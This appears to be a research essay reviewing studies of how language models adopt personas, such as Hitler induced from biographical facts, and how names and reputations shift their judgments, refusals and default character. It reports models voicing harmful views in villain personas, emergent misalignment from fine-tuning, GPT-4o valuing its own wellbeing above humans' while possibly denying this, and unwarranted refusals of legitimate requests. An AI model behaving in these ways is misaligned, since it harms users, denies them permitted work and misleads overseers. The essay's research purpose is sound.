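Berczi and colleagues compared two versions of the Terminator, who in the films is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. They found that Llama gave evil responses about 30% of the time as the 1984 version, while the 1995 version stayed at roughly 2% to 8% on both models they tested. GPT-4.1 had resisted the Hitler persona better than Llama, but as the 1984 Terminator it reached about 44% after a single example and later levelled off at 70% to 79%. How well a model resists one villain persona therefore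 does not reliably predict how well it resists another.

Three other sets of facts, about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds, induced no persona. Even 90 of these facts produced essentially no shift. The researchers conclude that facts induce a persona only if they point to a coherent character who is well represented in the pretraining text.

These failures make it unlikely that just any narrow list of facts would have the same effect as the Hitler facts. But the lists are imperfect controls because they don't describe a person, so they differ from those facts in more than lacking a famous villain. Facts about an invented man would be a better control, as would a mixture of facts from several people's lives.

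*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) comes closer, using real people who were presumably not in the models' training data. It placed questions and answers about each participant, such as their age, before transcripts of psychological experiments. This only slightly changed how well models predicted that participant's behaviour. The study didn't test moral views, but it suggests that a short biography has little influence when a model has nothing stored about the person.

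A similar pattern appears among the personas in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* Llama eventually identified with the more famous characters in 80% to 100% of answers, but never with obscure ones. The average across all of them was only 25% after ten facts, which misleadingly suggests a much slower switch than the one to Hitler.

These personas' opinions changed less than their names. A judge rated answers to open questions from 0 (an ordinary assistant) to 100 (deeply in character). The average rating rose from 5 without facts to 30 with 32 facts. An instruction produced an average of 59.

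Fame alone can't explain how readily a model adopts a figure's persona. Berczi and colleagues also tried Abraham Lincoln, Franklin Roosevelt and George Washington, who are about as well documented as anyone in history. After 32 facts, only 40% to 60% of responses were related to the presidents. Perhaps the chosen facts also fitted too many of the presidents' contemporaries, or perhaps Hitler's life contains more details unique to him.

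Qwen3 Next 80B needed more facts than Llama to adopt the Hitler persona, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant.

### Evidence for a persona

Berczi and colleagues explain the sudden switch with the same Bayesian reasoning as the persona selection model, in which each fact multiplies the odds of a character. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. In its simplest form,

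log-odds of the persona = *b* + *wk*,

where *b* is the log-odds before any facts appear, *k* is the number of facts and *w* is the weight of evidence each fact adds. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the persona. Converting back gives

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *wk*)).

Suppose the midpoint is at six facts and each fact has a weight of 0.8. The log-odds are zero at the midpoint, so *b* = −6 × 0.8 = −4.8. Each further fact multiplies the odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2.

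| Number of facts | Log-odds | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.8 | 1% |
| 2 | −3.2 | 4% |
| 4 | −1.6 | 17% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 83% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 96% |

The first two facts add three percentage points, while the two after the fourth add 33.

The account also offers a reason why the model would settle on a whole person. A single assumption, that the speaker is Hitler, explains all the facts together. If the model instead remained the assistant and treated each fact, such as its taste in music, as an exception, every exception would need its own improbable assumption. Bayesian reasoning favours the single assumption more strongly as the facts become more varied. Assuming a particular speaker does not explain facts about birds or dishes in this way, which would account for their failure.

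The equation comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, who tested a more complicated version:

log-odds = *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*) + *am*.

*N* is the number of examples and *γ* sets the strength of their evidence. If *α* is above zero, each new example adds less evidence than the one before. The last term covers steering, where *m* is the steering strength and *a* is its effect. In the illustration above, steering that added 1.6 to the log-odds would move the midpoint from six facts to four.

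Giving every fact the same weight is a convenient simplification, but it affects the predicted probability. If the weight diminished with *α* = 0.5, and the starting point and midpoint stayed the same, the probability at ten facts would be about 80% instead of 96%.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted their equation to small open models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, that were asked whether they would make various statements. The examples in the conversation expressed traits such as psychopathy, narcissism or moral nihilism. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. The equation also predicted how many examples the model would need before it switched, with a correlation of 0.97.

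This is impressive, but the experiment lacked a step that matters for historical figures. Its examples displayed the very trait that the researchers then measured. With Hitler, the model has to infer a person from the facts and then opinions from the person. If the inferred character had fixed values, the expected alignment score would be

(1 − *p*) × *A₀* + *p* × *A₁*,

where *A₀* is the assistant's score and *A₁* the persona's. Taking 92 for the assistant and 25 for Hitler (the middle of Llama's range at 32 facts), the illustrative curve predicts a score of about 59 at six facts and 28 at ten. The reported 53 would fall between six and seven facts.

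The uncertainty about the first row of the results therefore matters. If Llama scored 53 at six or seven facts, its values changed along with its identity, as Berczi and colleagues say they did. If it scored 53 at ten, it adopted the name first and the values more slowly. That would fit the other studies in which a model readily gives a character's name but only partly adopts the character's views. Publishing both scores for every number of facts would show which happened.

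The good fit of an S-shaped curve is limited support for the theory. A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, so almost any process that moves it from near one limit to near the other will trace something like an S. The effect of contrary evidence is stronger support. Berczi and colleagues report that ordinary AI-assistant answers in the conversation slow the switch to the Hitler persona, as the theory predicts. One reader wondered whether a robot would resist the persona better, since its cameras and microphones would supply constant evidence that it wasn't Hitler.

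### Does the model just play along?

One reader tried to repeat the experiment with 15 facts, and Llama commented on the profile being assembled. In one reply to the question about gender roles, Llama wrote that the person described probably held traditional views, then gave a neutral answer of its own. The reader suspected that Llama was following an implicit instruction to play a part, and that persona selection had little to do with it.

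The reader had supplied the facts in one user message, whereas the original experiment spread them over the conversation. A list of details about somebody's life naturally looks like a description of a third person. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same behaviour, and they didn't rely on this difference to explain it. They said that models detect that the user wants a particular persona and try to infer which one, which is why they call the effect "largely role-play".

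That concession substantially weakens the stronger interpretation, and the Bayesian account doesn't support it either. The same equation would describe a model that was inferring which character the user wanted it to play. Each fact would make Hitler a more likely answer, and the curve would look the same.

Later results from the same group support the concession. In *Personascope*, Berczi and colleagues tested plain biographical facts in 24 setups, covering four characters, three models and two numbers of facts, and classified all 24 as surface role-play. The models often gave the character's name but returned to being an AI when asked to step out of the role. Claude barely took on the characters. GPT-4.1, given Voldemort's biography, refused to say how a leader could silence critical journalists.

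Plain role-play predicts an easy return. Persona selection can also accommodate one, since a request to drop the character is strong evidence that the assistant should answer. But under persona selection we would expect the return to become harder as the facts accumulate, whereas the researchers describe a clean exit for the group as a whole, including the setups with 32 facts.

They still think the results bear on persona selection, because many models adopt the character's typical behaviour as well as the name. They think the difference may only be whether the model is "aware" that it is playing someone. In their first observations, some replies showed this awareness and spoke as the character, some showed it but described the character from outside, and some showed no sign of it. They also report that fine-tuning on harmless facts about a historical figure can change a model's answers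 on unrelated topics, and that early experiments suggest the model is role-playing less in that case.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) distinguishes the two in a more testable way. It counts a character as a persona only if the model adopts a stable profile that can be recognised again, and many characters that a model plays may not qualify. By this standard, researchers should check whether the Hitler induced by one set of facts gives the same opinions as the Hitler induced by another, and whether he keeps them when the subject changes.

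Self-consistency is another possible explanation. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* argues that models adopt personas that fit the behaviour already in the conversation, even though post-training aims to keep the assistant helpful and harmless. After ten answers that appear to be its own and describe Hitler's life, a model might continue as Hitler because that is the most consistent continuation, whether or not anyone wants it to play him.

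Researchers could separate these explanations without much work. They could state in the conversation that nobody wants the model to play a character, then measure how much of the drop in alignment remains. They could also separate the replies that show awareness of a role from those that don't, and score each group. If almost all the harmful opinions came from replies that showed this awareness, role-play would be enough to explain them.

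The results are relevant to moral reputation even if the model is role-playing. How it improvises a character it has inferred from clues still shows what it associates with that character, and Llama evidently associates Hitler with harmful opinions that it doesn't associate with harmless figures. Role-play is a bigger problem for any claim of leakage, which requires an effect that nobody asked for. If the model reasonably treats a list of personal facts as a request to be that person, then answering as Hitler follows the request as the model interpreted it.

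### Reputation or record?

The results also don't show whether the model draws on Hitler's record or his reputation, since either would lead to a low alignment score.

Berczi and colleagues found that the Hitler persona had relatively little effect on answers to many of the wider set of questions, particularly those about AI and society. This is weak evidence that the model was drawing on Hitler's record rather than his reputation. He left no opinions about AI, so his record would give the model little basis for an answer, whereas a model drawing on his reputation as an evil man could have invented evil opinions. But a question about AI may also prompt the model to answer as an AI assistant instead of as Hitler. Researchers could remove this ambiguity by asking about other subjects that Hitler never discussed and that have nothing to do with computers.

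Contested figures would make a better test, and Marie Antoinette is a promising example. There is no good evidence that she dismissed hungry people with "let them eat cake", as legend has it. In 1775, a year of bread riots, she wrote to her mother that the royal family was obliged to work for the people's happiness because they had been kind in spite of their misfortune. Researchers could induce her persona with facts that mention neither bread nor poverty, then ask what society should do about people who can't contribute economically, a question that *Personascope* already includes. A contemptuous answer would suggest that the persona reflects the legend, and one that showed a sense of duty would suggest that it reflects the letter. Researchers should look for callousness rather than a taste for luxury, since her extravagance is also part of the historical record.

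Machiavelli would be harder to interpret because his name has become a word for manipulation, and Machiavellianism is one of the traits that Bigelow and colleagues tested. *The Prince* advises rulers to deceive, so a persona that recommended deceit in politics could be drawing on either his writing or the modern meaning of his name. But Machiavelli served the Florentine republic for 14 years and later offered his poverty as proof of his honesty. Researchers could ask his persona about private life, for example whether to mislead a friend for money. If it recommended deceit there as readily as in politics, it would probably be drawing more on the meaning of "Machiavellian" than on Machiavelli's life and writing.

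Salieri would be hard for the model to recognise, because facts about his life as a court composer might fit a dozen other musicians, and the model never adopted the personas of obscure figures in the earlier experiment. Mentioning Mozart would identify him immediately, but would also introduce the legend of their rivalry. The researchers would therefore have to establish that the model had identified Salieri from other facts before interpreting its answers about a gifted rival. The same check matters for every contested figure, since a mild answer could mean either that the model is portraying the figure as fair-minded or that it never adopted the persona.

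Researchers could also keep the person the same and vary the reputation. Chinese and American students disagreed about communist dictators, so researchers could give the same model the same facts about Mao in Chinese and in English. Repeating this with Einstein would measure how much the language alone changes the answers. If Mao's persona became harsher in English and Einstein's did not, Mao's reputation would be a likely cause, but not a certain one, because Chinese and English writers also choose different parts of his record to write about.

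Researchers need an independent account of what the figure did or believed. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), models told to imitate real politicians sometimes gave plausible arguments, with true details from the politician's life, for a position the politician had not taken in the vote. A reader without the voting record could easily have thought these imitations were accurate. Historical figures rarely leave anything as clear as a vote on the question a researcher wants to ask, so historians would have to write down what they would predict from the record before anyone sees the model's answers.

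## How the assistant treats people it judges or is asked about

In most conversations, the assistant isn't asked to play a character. It marks essays, summarises news and gives advice about quarrels, and some of the people involved have good or bad reputations. If a person's reputation changes the mark or the advice, role-play can't explain the change.

The best-controlled experiments use people who don't exist, because researchers can then decide everything the model knows about them.

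### A good deed last week

In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) gave eight small open models a record of one thing somebody did last week, followed by an unrelated decision. In one example, a utility company has credited Alex with €30 by mistake, and Alex can return all, half or none of it. The record describes a good deed, a bad deed or something neutral, such as "having an opinion", while the decision and the options stay the same.

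The 360 deeds came from a collection of everyday behaviours that people had rated as good, bad or neutral. The researchers combined them with 120 decisions about helping, fairness, honesty and responsibility, and kept a third of the combinations for the final test. They measured the probability the model assigned to each option, and rotated the option letters so that a bias toward "A" would not be mistaken for a moral preference. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of the most moral option, compared with a neutral record.

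| Model | After a good deed | After a bad deed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +9.7 | −5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.8 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.2 | −2.2 |
| Ministral 8B | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.9 | −1.5 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.3 | +0.1 |

For Gemma 2 9B, the difference between a good and a bad record was 15.4 points, or 1.654 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 5.2. If the model would return all the money 50% of the time after a bad record, it would do so 84% of the time after a good one. A starting probability of 80% would rise to 95%, and one of 99% would rise by less than one point. A large change in log-odds can therefore change the probability very little. Steering Qwen towards the moral option multiplied the odds of that option by about 12 but raised its average probability by only 0.8 points.

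In log-odds, a good deed had a statistically clear effect in five models and a bad deed in only one. La Cava and Tagarelli don't establish why. A bad deed might push a model toward both worse and better behavior, since psychologists have found that some wrongdoers carry on and others make amends. Ministral's slight improvement after a bad deed would fit this, but it is within the margin of error. Post-training may also discourage the selfish option regardless of the record. The asymmetry doesn't hold in every model, as the bad deed moved OLMo 2 7B's probabilities slightly more than the good one did.

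The most revealing test attributed the good deed to someone else. If the model were judging Alex, another person's good deed should not matter. The swap clearly reduced the effect in four models, but between 44% and 67% of it remained. In Gemma 2 9B, the log-odds rose by 1.04 when Alex had done the good deed and by 0.59 when someone else had. More than half of the effect in that model therefore does not depend on Alex's character, and may come from the moral tone of the prompt.

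Pleasant events with no moral content also moved Gemma 2 9B, by 0.41. Good deeds had a clearly larger effect than such events in only two of the eight models. The models' internals give better evidence of something specifically moral, because steering along the direction from neutral records to good ones usually changed choices more than steering along a direction built from pleasant events.

These prompts also begin "You are Alex", so the model is playing a role, though a minimal one. A model that returns the money after a good deed may just be keeping Alex's behavior consistent. Researchers could test the assistant's own judgment more directly by asking it to decide something about Alex, such as whether to lend him money.

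### Adding up a person's acts

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, tested whether a model's verdict on a person follows from its verdicts on the separate things that person did. Ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, repeatedly had to choose the morally better of two people.

In the first round, each person had done one of 229 things. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which beating a highly rated opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. In the second round, each person had done two things, and the models compared 160 such people. The researchers then fitted

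rating of the person = *α* + *β* × (rating of act 1 + rating of act 2).

On average, the sum of the two acts explained 73% of the variation in a model's ratings of people. The slope *β* averaged 0.86, so people's ratings differed less than their acts would suggest. The rating method accounts for part of this, since a simulated judge who simply added the acts had a measured slope of 0.97 instead of 1. After correction for this effect, the models' slopes averaged 0.89, and all were below 1.

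Adding up the ratings of a person's acts fails most clearly to predict the models' preferences when one act is extreme. Suppose one person ran into a burning building to save a stranger and once punched a friend in an argument, while another did two small kindnesses, such as returning a lost wallet. Zhang and colleagues compared groups of people like these whose acts had almost the same total rating (2119 and 2120). All ten models preferred the group with the heroic act, by an average of 35 points. Under the Elo formula used in chess, a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons, so the preference is mild. It held up in several checks, including one that used people's ratings of how extreme the acts were.

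People may not share this preference. When 25 participants compared such pairs, they chose the person the models preferred 62% of the time, and the margin of error included an even split. When one person's acts were plainly better, the figure was 91%.

The experiment used exactly two acts per person, so it can't distinguish adding from averaging. The difference would matter for historical figures, who have long records. Mentioning a reformer's small kindnesses would improve the verdict if models add, but worsen it if they average.

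Neither study involves famous people. Alex is invented, and the second study identifies each person only as "a person who" did something. The results therefore show how models respond to deeds described in the prompt, not to reputations learned in training. A famous name might have a larger effect, because the training data contains so much about that person, or a smaller one, if post-training has made the model cautious about judging real people.

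The rating method would make this easy to test. Researchers could put Lincoln's or Stalin's name on one of the two-act descriptions, using acts that either man could have done, and measure the name's effect as the difference between the new rating and the one the acts predict. They could also test Salieri's name. If it lowered the rating, that would be evidence that the model was relying on the legend.

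### Impressions of the person asking

The assistant may also form an impression of the user, who is usually anonymous, from their writing. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) looked for impressions of warmth and competence in three small open models. They had each model write messages from users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", and trained probes to recover the traits from the model's activations.

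The probes classified warmth with about 80–90% accuracy and competence with 75–85%. Asking the model was much less accurate. When the "user" asked what impression the model had of them, its accuracy was close to chance because it nearly always called them warm and competent. It did somewhat better when the researchers said a third person had written the message. A model may therefore call a user warm and competent even when its activations encode a less favorable impression.

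Deas and McKeown then applied the probes to the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations. Users whom the probes scored as warmer or more competent tended to get better answers, as graded by a larger Llama model. The odds of a higher grade were 1.6 to 2.9 times as great for users with a warmth score of 1 as for users with a score of 0, depending on the model. The models also used 50–69% fewer hedging words with users at the top of the competence scale than with users at the bottom.

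These are correlations, and the analysis controlled only for the length of the message and the reply. A vague, irritable message is harder to answer well, regardless of the model's impression of the sender. To show that this impression affects the model's answers, researchers would need to ask the same question in different tones, or steer the model along the probe's direction and grade the answers.

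The dialect results are better controlled because they compare matched texts. The probes scored African American Language lower than White Mainstream English, clearly on competence and slightly on warmth. The researchers did not measure whether the answers to these texts were also worse. Even so, a low score can evidently come from an association with a group rather than from anything the user did.

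### The same words under different names

Attribution experiments use the names of real people who have reputations. Researchers show a model the same text under several names, so the text can't explain any difference in the model's responses.

In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) used 1,075 social media posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties: Pedro Sánchez on the centre-left, Alberto Núñez Feijóo on the centre-right and Santiago Abascal on the radical right. They removed the leaders' names from the posts, then presented each post once with no author and once under each leader's name. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B judged the posts while playing 791 invented people, whose descriptions included their lives and values but not their politics.

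Support was scored as +1, neutrality as 0 and rejection as −1. Sánchez's and Feijóo's names each lowered the average score by 0.10, and Abascal's lowered it by 0.19. A fall of 0.19 would result if 19 of every 100 judgments moved from support to neutral. About two thirds of the judgments did not change.

The gap between Abascal and the others is more informative than the falls themselves, because the anonymous version gave no author. Yeste and colleagues made up two Spanish names to check that the model wouldn't claim to recognise just anyone, but they did not attribute posts to them. Attributing posts to these names would have shown how much of the 0.10 comes from having any named author. A source label may have little effect in some settings. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), four models' agreement with various statements stayed high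 overall when the researchers attributed them to an AI model.

The penalty also depended on whom the model was playing:

| Persona's politics | Sánchez | Feijóo | Abascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Centre | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| Right | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.07 |

Good role-play would produce much of this pattern, since real Spanish voters also prefer the leader closest to them. Even the centre's dislike of Abascal matches opinion polls, so it might reflect accurate role-play rather than the model's own judgment. The obvious next step is to repeat the experiment with the assistant playing no role.

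A keyword check found that at least 46% of the posts were implausible under one of the names. For example, a post that speaks for the government could only be Sánchez's. Implausible attributions had the largest penalties, which could be a reaction to the mismatch rather than to the politician.

Elbouanani and colleagues avoided both problems in their name-swapping test, which showed that models classify a sentence differently depending on the politician named in it. They used only sentences that no substitution would make false or ungrammatical. They also gave every politician an invented counterpart of the same gender, birth year and country, so they could separate what a model associates with the politician from what it associates with the politician's demographic group.

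A much larger audit, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), covers 16 models and includes companies and countries as well as politicians. A model's bias for or against a name in artificial sentences correlated strongly with its bias in real ones. A stored reputation could explain why the bias persists across wordings, but so could an association with the name as a word.

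Historical figures would suit a study of moral reputation better than living politicians, because people's opinions of living politicians are mostly partisan and keep changing. On the Spanish right, the personas' ranking of the leaders matched every monthly poll up to the end of 2024 but only 4 of the 20 polls since.

### What a named person's welfare is worth

A model could also treat some people's welfare as more important than others'. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimates this from thousands of forced choices between two outcomes, such as saving a child from a terminal illness or saving an AI model from deletion. From these choices it calculates a utility for each outcome, meaning a number that is higher the more often the model prefers it. For *N* units of some good *X*, it fits the curve

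*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* are specific to *X*. Two amounts of different goods are worth the same to the model when their utilities are equal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the good is years of healthy life, *a* is 1 for everyone, and *b* is 3 for Lincoln and 1 for Stalin. One year for Lincoln then has a utility of 3, and Stalin would need e², or about 7.4, years to match it.

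*Utility Engineering* applied this method to specific individuals. GPT-4o's choices ranked its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans. The choices also implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such preferences when asked directly.

However, an exchange rate between two named people would be hard to interpret morally. A model might prefer a year of life for Lincoln because it thinks he deserves it, or because of the good he would do with it. The second reason is compatible with valuing everyone equally, because it concerns the welfare of other people. Researchers could reduce this problem by replacing years of life with something that has little effect on others, such as an afternoon's headache on the last day of each person's life.

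The exchange rates might also depend on the setting. *Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o's preferences were stable across languages, phrasings and long stretches of unrelated programming text. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences between countries changed with the deployment context. So a ranking of people from forced choices might not predict how an assistant would treat them in its ordinary work.

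### Refusals that depend on the name

Chatbots sometimes refuse a request about one person and accept the same request about another. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024), researchers asked models for disinformation about 50 British members of parliament. Three of the models refused often enough to compare, and on average they refused requests about Labour women most often and Conservative men least often. Accusations such as drug possession or colluding with China drew more refusals than others, and the models largely refused the same ones.

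Refusals can also be erratic. Luz de Araujo and Roth measured how often models refused to answer while playing various personas. Among political figures, models refused most often as Hitler (12% on average), followed by the Austrian far-right politician Jörg Haider (9%). These rates seem to reflect reputation, but rates also differed between personas that meant the same thing, such as different wordings of "helpful assistant".

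Newer models can refuse much more often on some political topics than on others. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of political prompts about abortion but only 2.5% of those about Ukraine. A chatbot that refuses to praise a politician may therefore be avoiding a topic the politician is known for. Refusals were less common overall in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), where five recent models refused between 1% and 10% of requests, many of which asked for one side of a political argument.

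A language model may refuse to talk about someone because the name triggers a filter or fixed rule, without weighing anything the person did. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) examines descriptions of political figures and separates open refusals from answers that leave out important facts. It also checks whether the same refusal text recurs, which would suggest a filter or fixed rule.

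### Reactions to keywords

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that many odd responses come from accidental patterns in post-training data. Developers assemble this data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. If most examples that mention a subject are refusals, the model may learn to refuse whenever that subject comes up.

One automated search for bad answers breaks prompts down into features, such as a topic or a style of phrasing, then combines them into new prompts and keeps the combinations that produce bad answers. For example, it found that GPT-5.1 refused to answer a legitimate educational question about the Holocaust. It also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write an ordinary piece of code, apparently because the request contained financial words such as "invoice" and "voucher".

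Claude's moral opinion of vouchers is not a plausible explanation for the second refusal, so the first may not reflect a judgment of the Nazis either. But Murray and colleagues could not inspect GPT-5.1's training data, so they inferred their explanation of the Holocaust refusal from how the refusal looks. They also do not show how common such refusals are. For several models, all 75 of the search's final results were unwarranted refusals, but the search was designed to find them.

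The researchers have stronger evidence for a different failure in Tülu 3, whose training data is public. About 250 training examples taught the model to correct false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. After this training, the model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The error became less common when the researchers removed the examples with false claims or added examples with true ones. The model was responding to the form of the question, but someone who saw only its answer about Franklin might mistake it for a low opinion of him.

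Names can act as keywords too. *You are grounded!* (2020) tested how older models completed sentences about people identified only by a first name. For several versions of GPT-2, the names with the most negative completions included Donald and Bernie, although nothing in the sentences referred to Trump or Sanders. The models had apparently extended their associations with the politicians to other people with the same first names.

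### Separating the word from the person

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need some prompts that use the name Stalin without referring to the Soviet leader, and others that refer to him without using the name. The first kind could mention M. K. Stalin, an Indian politician whose father named him after the Soviet leader. The assistant could grade the same essay on beekeeping several times, with a different note about the author each time, since the two explanations predict different grades.

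| Note about the author | If the model reacts to the word | If the model judges the person |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Stalin | Lower mark | Lower mark |
| M. K. Stalin, the Indian politician | Lower mark | Little change |
| The cobbler's son from Gori who ruled the Soviet Union until 1953 | Little change | Lower mark |
| A survivor of Stalin's labour camps | Lower mark | No change, or a higher mark |

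The third note still contains the word "Soviet", so it needs a control, such as a similar description of Mikhail Gorbachev. The researchers should also check that the model recognises the description. The marks should be for something like spelling, where the author's character is irrelevant.

Refusals allow a simpler test. Researchers could ask for a speech praising Stalin and a speech condemning him, both of the same length and for the same classroom exercise. A model that reacts only to the name should refuse both about equally often, while one that acts on a moral judgment should refuse mainly the praise. With an open model such as Tülu 3, researchers could also add training examples that answer ordinary questions about Stalin. If the model stopped refusing but still rated him as harshly as before, its refusals probably did not depend on that judgment.

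## Whether reputations reach the assistant's default character

If an assistant gave an essay a lower mark because Stalin wrote it, his reputation would affect only that answer. But it could also change the assistant's own character, so that a student who has been asking about Stalin gets harsher advice about a flatmate. There is good evidence that the assistant's character can shift during a conversation, but hardly any that a particular figure's reputation can make it better or worse.

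### Where the assistant sits among other characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the characters that three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) can play. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they wrote 275 roles and five instructions for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every instruction, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. GPT-4.1 mini judged how fully each answer played the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the answers that played it. They also collected 1,200 answers from each model in its default character.

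They then used principal component analysis to find the main ways the roles differed. In all three models, the largest component ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to professionals, such as analysts and consultants. The ordinary assistant was almost at the professional end. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the outermost roles on each component, it was 0.03 from the professional end of this component and at least 0.27 from the nearer end of each of the next nine.

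The Assistant Axis is a simpler way to get nearly the same direction:

*v* = *a* − *r*,

where *a* is the average activation of the ordinary assistant and *r* is the average over all the fully played roles.

The study's roles are types such as teacher, pirate and demon rather than named people, so it provides no direct evidence about anyone's reputation. The axis also doesn't run from good to bad, since a bard is not morally worse than an analyst. Gandhi and Stalin might well be about equally far from the assistant, because neither speaks much like a consultant.

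### Moving a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues steered the models along the axis while giving them 50 roles close to the assistant. A model told to be an economist usually still says it is an AI. When asked where it came from, Qwen answered that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. When steered further, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, poetic prose.

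The researchers also tried 1,100 prompts that tell a model to be someone who would go along with a harmful request. These prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. Pushing the models towards the assistant character greatly reduced the rate, and they mostly offered a harmless alternative rather than refusing.

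The axis has an effect even in pretrained models, which have no assistant character. When the researchers steered the pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama towards the assistant end, the models completed "My job is to" more often with the work of therapists and consultants and less often with religious callings. The assistant therefore seems to draw on the helpful professionals in the training text. In a loose sense, then, the reputations of occupations do reach the assistant's default character. Nobody has yet shown that individual figures such as Gandhi or Lincoln influence it. Adding them to the list of roles and comparing their activations with the assistant's would be a first step.

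### How conversations move the assistant

Lu and colleagues studied drift by having other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each kind of subject. The tested models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted from it when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI.

The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The assistant's position therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written, which makes lasting leakage less likely. When the student asks about the flatmate, that question should affect the assistant's position more than the earlier discussion of Stalin.

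But a quarrel with a flatmate is also an emotional problem, so it might cause drift no matter whom the student had asked about before. Two other reasons for caution are that the users were simulated and that none of the three models was among the most capable available.

Drift matters because models tend to behave worse when they move away from the assistant's default character. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model one of the 275 roles and asked it an innocent question, then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the model complied. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so distance explained only about 15% to 27% of the variation.

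Much of the rest may depend on which character the model had moved towards. The angel and the demon were at similar distances from the assistant, but the demon complied more often. Anthropic quotes part of the angel's instruction, which describes a guardian "embodying pure benevolence". This comparison is the closest the study comes to showing an effect of moral reputation, because two characters similarly far from the assistant had different effects on an unrelated request. The difference isn't leakage, since the researchers had told the model to be a demon and never withdrew the instruction.

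Lu and colleagues could also stop the drift, with a method they call activation capping. If *v* has length 1 and *τ* is the lowest position they allow on the axis, they replace the activations *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(*h·v* − *τ*, 0).

Suppose *τ* is 5. If a reply is at 7, the second term is zero and nothing changes. If it is at 2, the formula adds 3*v*, which raises it to 5. The best settings cut harmful answers to the role-based prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four ability tests.

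If a Stalin effect were found, capping could help explain it. If the advice about the flatmate became milder again under the cap, the conversation would probably have shifted the assistant's character. If the advice stayed harsh, word association would be a more likely cause.

### The features behind emergent misalignment

The examples of the angel and the demon suggest that a bad character needs its own representation, separate from distance from the assistant. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found something like this in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Theirs had 2.1 million features, with up to 64 active on any one word or part of a word. They trained it on the pretrained version of GPT-4o because they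 expected the important features to form during pretraining.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight areas, from health to car maintenance, and separately on insecure code. For every feature, they calculated

change = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before,

using 44 questions that tend to reveal misaligned behaviour. They took the 1,000 features that had increased most, steered the original GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that had the strongest effect on its behaviour.

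The feature with the strongest effect was named "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model produced answers like those of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed their misbehaviour. The change in this feature alone distinguished every misaligned model from the others in the study.

Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o made all the sets of bad advice easier for the model to predict and almost all the sets of good advice harder. This also fits the persona selection model, in which training favours characters likely to have given the replies in the training data.

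The researchers interpreted the feature by finding the web texts that activated it most, and concluded that these were usually quotations from morally questionable characters. At least some of the speakers were real. One of the paper's three published examples is a transcript from January 1941 in which a German fighter pilot, Budde, and a corporal, Bartels, laugh about their attacks on England. Another, a news report on an Australian award for sexist remarks, quotes a slogan about rape that students had printed on drink holders. The third is a mock history of Texas in the Second World War.

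OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) puts the servicemen under the heading "Nazi war criminal", alongside a "Fiction villain" from Harry Potter fan fiction and a "Misogynist". The longer extract describes an attack on a crowd in Ashford, remembered as fun, but doesn't mention a trial or Nazi party membership. The heading is OpenAI's own summary of the passage.

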